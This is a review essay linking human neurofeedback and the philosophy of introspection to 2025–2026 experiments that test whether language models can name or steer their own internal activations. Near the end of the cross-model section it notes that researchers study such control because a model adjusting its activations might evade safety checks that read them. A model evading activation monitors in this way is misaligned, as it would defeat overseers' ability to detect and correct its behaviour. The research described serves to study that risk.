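Shoemaker's argument is about how access works now. He holds that a rational person's belief and her knowledge of it are not independent, and this would be true whether she had learned to report her beliefs at home or in a laboratory. Truetemp's problem is also in the present, because he has no reason to trust his beliefs about temperature. A man born with a tempucomp would have the same problem. Someone born with Nora's ability would have less reason to trust it than Nora does, having no scores to go by. The worry about instruments applies to present access only while the trainee still needs correcting.

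Two people with equal scores could still differ in how their access works now. People use natural access without being asked. A hungry person looks for food, and a person who notices that she is getting angry may leave the room. Nora answers when a prompt sounds, and she may never use her ability for anything else. Kamiya's subjects went a little further when they called out their states without a bell. The trainee from Garfinkel's therapy who now remembers to eat and drink went further still, if the therapy was the cause. An experimenter could look for this difference by giving trainees a task in which knowing their own state would help, without telling them so, and comparing them with people who had the ability before the study.

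## The neurofeedback design applied to language models, 2025 and 2026

Nobody can follow everything that happens in Nora's brain when she answers "A", so it is hard to find out what her answer depends on. A language model is easier to inspect. It is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word or part of a word, called a token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can record all these numbers, which they call activations. In 2025 and 2026, several teams replaced the brain signal in neurofeedback with activations and asked whether a model could learn to name or change its own activity.

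### Labels computed from a model's own activity

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used short first-person descriptions of actions, some morally acceptable and some not. They began by making a label for each sentence. The model read the sentence, and the researchers averaged its activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gave a single list of numbers, h. They then chose a direction, which is a list of weights w of the same length, and calculated

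a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The label was 1 if a was above the median for the sentences and 0 if it was below. For example, if the list had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then a would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. With a median of 1.5, the label would be 1. The researchers in Kyoto used the same kind of weighted sum to convert voxel activity into the size of a disc.

Li and colleagues used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They also used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence, ranked from most variation to least. Most of these components had little connection with morality and no obvious meaning.

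The model then saw a conversation in which each sentence appeared as a separate reply, followed by its label. The instructions described the label as a score for "the activation of your brain" and asked the model to work out how to calculate it. After several examples, the model saw a new sentence, and the researchers checked which label the model gave it. This resembles Kamiya's bell experiment, except that the model sees the right answers without having to guess first. The two labels were about equally common and came in random order, so copying the last one would not have helped.

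Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and best, and did fairly well on the highest-ranked principal components but worse on the lower ones. A simple classifier with direct access to the activations did much better than the model on the moral direction and all the components. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their internal activity. In the abstract of the published version, they add that this is "only a small subset" of it.

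They also tested whether the model could control its activations. In one version, they asked it to write a new sentence imitating one of the labels. In the other, they filled in the reply with a sentence picked at random, so the model could change its activations only by processing the same words differently. The activations moved in the required direction in both versions, but much less in the second. Control was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components affected it more than they affected the average component, but prompts aimed at the 128th or a later one did not. The researchers inferred that the model could control between 32 and 128 of the thousands of dimensions of its activity.

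The activations depend on the sentence, so a model may be able to label them correctly from the text alone. If the label 1 tends to go with kind acts, a model can learn this pattern and answer "1" when the next sentence describes a kind act. A person who knew nothing about the model's activations could do the same. Li and colleagues don't claim that their task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They say its advantage is that the experimenter can specify exactly which internal activity the model has to report. But that precision doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer.

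### What the words give away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this objection in two ways. First, they randomly shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before running the regression. The regression still produced a direction, and every sentence still had a value along it, so a model with access to its activations could in principle have learned the new labels. But the direction was no longer related to morality, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

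This is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues had already found that models learn some directions and not others, and do badly on directions along which the activations vary little. A regression on shuffled labels may well have picked out such a direction. If so, the model could have failed this test even if it had access to its more prominent activity.

In the second test, Singh and colleagues gave the principal-component labels to a simple classifier that saw only the initial encoding of the sentence, meaning the numbers that the model assigns to each token before its first layer. These numbers don't depend on the surrounding words. The classifier saw their average over the sentence, so it had rough information about which words were there, but none about their order or the model's later processing. With the same number of labelled examples, it predicted the labels as well as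 the model did or better. Singh and colleagues report this for the first component and say that the others gave similar results, as did the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

This is the same problem as cue-reading in human trainees. The model's words vary with its activations, much as a cough accompanies a change in heart rate, and anyone can read them. The classifier, like Gannon with her intercom and second screen, works from these outward signs. Since it does as well as the model from the words alone, the model's correct answers are not evidence of a private source of information. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model ignores its activations, since the two may reach the same answers in different ways. Singh and colleagues accept that another version of the task might demonstrate access.

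Singh and colleagues found the same thing in a related experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, such as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations represented each of the two answers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to name the group after seeing thirty examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the answer it knew and 54 per cent about the contradiction. A classifier that saw only the initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 55 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that it relied on how common the names are, since models remember facts about common things better. The classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from thirty, so the comparison shows that the names are informative, but not that an outsider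 could learn the task as quickly as the model.

Singh and colleagues also argue that outperforming an outsider would not be enough for introspection. A model does everything by means of its activations, including deciding whether a film review is favourable, and no one calls that introspection. They therefore add a second condition, that the report must come from a state inside the model that represents another of its states. A rule that produced the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activations became unusually large would fail this condition even if the sentence were always true, because the rule would be a trigger, like the device in Mr Truetemp's head. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for this condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. The condition also demands more than the self-detection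 accounts of introspection that Schwitzgebel describes.

### The same sentence fifty times

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) redesigned the control task so that the words could not reveal the answer. They define a model as having privileged access to a quantity if the model can work it out because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't reliably do so.

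Aoki and colleagues told the model to play a game for the highest possible score, always replying with the same given sentence. After each reply, they measured its activations and showed it a score from 0 to 100. The score came from a classifier they had trained beforehand to recognise, for example, positive and negative sentiment. The model did this fifty times without learning what the score measured. The design closely resembles decoded neurofeedback in people, in which the trainee knows only that a larger disc is better. Li and colleagues had also fixed the words in one version of their control task, but their examples still showed the model what kind of sentence to aim for. Aoki and colleagues suspect that the model planned a kind sentence and that traces of the plan appeared while it processed the words the researchers had substituted.

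Each session ran three times, once with scores that rewarded positive activity, once with scores that rewarded negative activity, and once with random scores. The experiments used four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the sentiment experiments, the model's activity became more positive over the fifty turns under all three kinds of score. Maaz and colleagues had found the same pattern in people, whose alpha rose whether the feedback was real, taken from another person, or absent.

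The researchers then compared the sessions that rewarded positive activity with those that rewarded negative activity, making 120 comparisons across three kinds of sentence, four models, five layers and two measures. In 45 of them, the difference was significant and in the right direction. The correction for multiple tests should keep false positives to about one in twenty of these, so luck doesn't explain the result. But all the differences were small, under half a standard deviation, and the significant ones were concentrated in the sentiment sentences (24 of 40) and in one model, Qwen3-8B (19 of 30). When the models were told that the score came from their internal activity, the number of significant results fell slightly, to 38.

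The full results give another reason for doubt. The researchers tested only for differences in the right direction. In at least ten of the sixty comparisons that used the activations, the difference was in the wrong direction and large enough to have been significant if they had tested for it. This should not happen so often if the model was controlling its activity.

Some of the successes may also have a simpler cause. A model reads its score as text, and a high score, being good news, may make its activity slightly more positive. If so, when the researchers reward positive activity, a rise brings a higher score, which pushes the activity up further. When they reward negative activity, a rise brings a lower score, which holds it back. The two kinds of session would then drift apart in the right direction without the model controlling anything, which would explain why sentiment gave the most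 successes. The bells in the experiment by Davelaar and colleagues raise a similar doubt.

In an earlier abstract of *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models did not demonstrate control over privileged representations. In the September 2026 version, they write that the models did not demonstrate reliable control, which fits the 45 significant results better. They also say that failure on their task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, but that success would be evidence for it.

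### Other models as outsiders

Neither experiment had directly compared a model with an outsider attempting the same task. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by separating two roles. On each of about twenty turns, a writer model composed a sentence to try to raise or lower a score. The score came from a subject model's activations as it read the sentence. Each of five models wrote for itself and for each of the others.

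Baldelli and colleagues used 42 different scores, most of which they designed to be hard to guess from the words. Some used random directions among the lower principal components, and others measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. They set the scale so that a typical sentence scored 50 and the extremes of ordinary text were about 100 points apart. From each real session's result, they subtracted the result of a control session with random scores.

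A model might do well on its own scores simply because it is good at the game, or because its activations are easy to move. To allow for both, the researchers estimated the effect that each pairing should have from the pairings of different models:

expected effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's responsiveness

Suppose the average shift is 8 points, a model is 10 points better than average as a writer, and its activations move 3 points more than average. It should then move its own score by 8 + 10 + 3 = 21 points. If it moved its score by 30 points, the extra 9 would suggest that it had information about itself that the other writers lacked.

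None of the five models had a significant surplus of this kind. By the last turn, Google's Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, but they moved the other models' scores about as much. The other three moved their own scores by less than a point. A capable model can evidently learn from the scores alone which sentences move them, even when the researchers have tried to make that difficult. The result supports the suspicion Singh and colleagues had about naming activity and extends it to controlling activity.

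In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues held the sentence fixed, as Aoki and colleagues had, and tested ten models over thirty turns. They asked each model to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others, and measured control by the gap between the two. Three models showed a gap by the last turn. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest, at 1.8 points, and Qwen3.6-27B came next with 1.1 points, while Gemma-4-31B managed only 0.4. The other seven were all within 0.2 points of zero.

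This is the best evidence so far that a model can act on its own activity. The models couldn't choose their words, so writing skill couldn't help them. The good-news explanation is also less plausible here, because only two of the 42 scores measured sentiment. Still, 1.8 points is very small on a scale where ordinary sentences differ by 100. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise the score than when it is trying to lower it, so they trust only sustained effects that survive averaging. The models had between 9 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers say that larger ones might behave differently. All three teams studied control partly because a model that could adjust its activations might be able to evade safety checks that read them.

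The effect is small, and it concerns control. Participants in the experiments of Schurger, Stirner and Muñoz-Moldes had to say whether their score would be high before seeing it, but none of these models had to. Researchers could easily add that test to the fixed-sentence task by asking the model to predict its next score, and giving another model the same history of scores and the same question. If the first model predicted better, its advantage could not have come from remembering earlier scores, because both models had seen them.

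### Sham feedback, transfer and experience

These experiments use random scores as sham feedback. This sham is cruder than those in human studies, because real scores change gradually from turn to turn and random ones do not. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying recorded scores, as researchers do for yoked human participants, but found no good way to do it. With the sentence fixed and no randomness in the model's replies, replaying a session's own scores would reproduce that session exactly. They could have replayed scores from a session with a different sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary.

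In other ways the comparison is better than any human study could make. The same model can go through the real session and the sham session from the same starting condition, without remembering either, whereas Kamiya's trainees could not go back to being untrained. Researchers are also beginning to add controls beyond the sham. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a set of tests of what models can report about their own computation, checks whether a report beats a sham, a disturbance of matched impact and an observer who works from the visible text.

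Transfer has no good counterpart in these studies. Li and colleagues tested the model on new sentences, which is a form of transfer. But the model's parameters never changed, so whatever it learned lasted only for that conversation. Human trainees practise for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain. Li and colleagues suggest that a closer human equivalent would be neurofeedback under a drug that blocked those changes.

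To give a model a lasting skill, researchers have to fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters on further examples. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models to choose between, for example, two refrigerators, using randomly chosen weights for features such as price. The models were never shown the weights. When asked how much each feature counted, they gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they were actually using. Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models further on examples of accurate answers about their own weights. The correlation rose to about 0.75 on kinds of choice not included in this second training. It also rose, from between 0.40 and 0.46 to about 0.70, for preferences the models had before any of the training.

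This is feedback training in much the same sense as Kamiya's, and unlike most human trainees, the models improved on things they had not practised. A model could not guess the weights from common sense, because they were random, or read them off its choices, because it reported them in a separate conversation. An outsider who watched enough choices could still estimate them. Plunkett and colleagues also note that the first training may have stored facts about the model's preferences, which it later recalled, as a person may know that she is impatient without observing her impatience at that moment. Singh and colleagues worry more generally that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for one task. That is a flaw for their question, which is whether a model already had introspective ability, but a new mechanism would be the hoped-for result in a study of whether training can create access,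 provided that it detects the model's own states.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a later fine-tuning study, trained models to report simple signals in their own activations. It concludes that its results neither support nor deny privileged access in models without such training. It proposes training a different model to predict the first one's answers, which would again give the trainee's task to an outsider.

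Nothing in these experiments corresponds to experience. Li and colleagues say that they use words such as "metacognition" without implying that models are conscious. Aoki and colleagues collected what they call self-reports, but they asked the model whether the sentence it had just repeated was negative or positive, which is a question about the sentence rather than the model's own state. Asking a model how its activity felt would not fill the gap. Human reports are already hard to interpret, and a model trained on human writing can fluently describe a calm or effortful state regardless of its activations.

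### Where the comparison with people fails

The alpha of Kamiya's subjects rose and fell while nothing around them changed. A language model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text in front of it, so when they differ between two sentences, some difference in the text is the cause. This makes cue-reading hard to exclude when models label sentences, because the cue produces the state rather than just accompanying it, as a long wait may accompany high alpha.

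Privileged access can't mean quite the same thing for a model as for a person. Anyone who has a copy of the model and the text can run the model on the text and read every activation, which no observer can do with a person. If the outsider is allowed a copy, no model has privileged access to anything, so whether a model has it depends on how much the outsider is allowed to know. Aoki and colleagues allow only the text. Siyuan Song and colleagues, whose proposal Singh and colleagues discuss, count a model as introspecting only if it is more reliable than any method that is open to a third party and takes no more computation than the model's own. On that standard, a classifier that uses only the initial encoding is a serious rival, because it takes so little computation.

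The same openness lets researchers run tests that they can't run on people. They can change a model's activations directly while leaving the text alone, which would give them a state that varies without any visible sign, as Kamiya had. Slucki, Adam and Porter did something comparable when they pressed on the inside of a monkey's intestine, but they could not choose the exact pattern of nerve activity that resulted. However, direct changes can push a model into states that it would never reach by reading. Li and colleagues see an advantage in feedback because it keeps the activations within their normal range.

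If a model passed a behavioural test, researchers could also look for the mechanism. They could trace which activations its report depends on, switch those off, and see whether the model could still do the original task but no longer report on it. Singh and colleagues think it is realistic to require this kind of evidence for models. In people, it has to come from accidents such as Roger's brain damage, or from numbing the relevant patch of skin with an injection.
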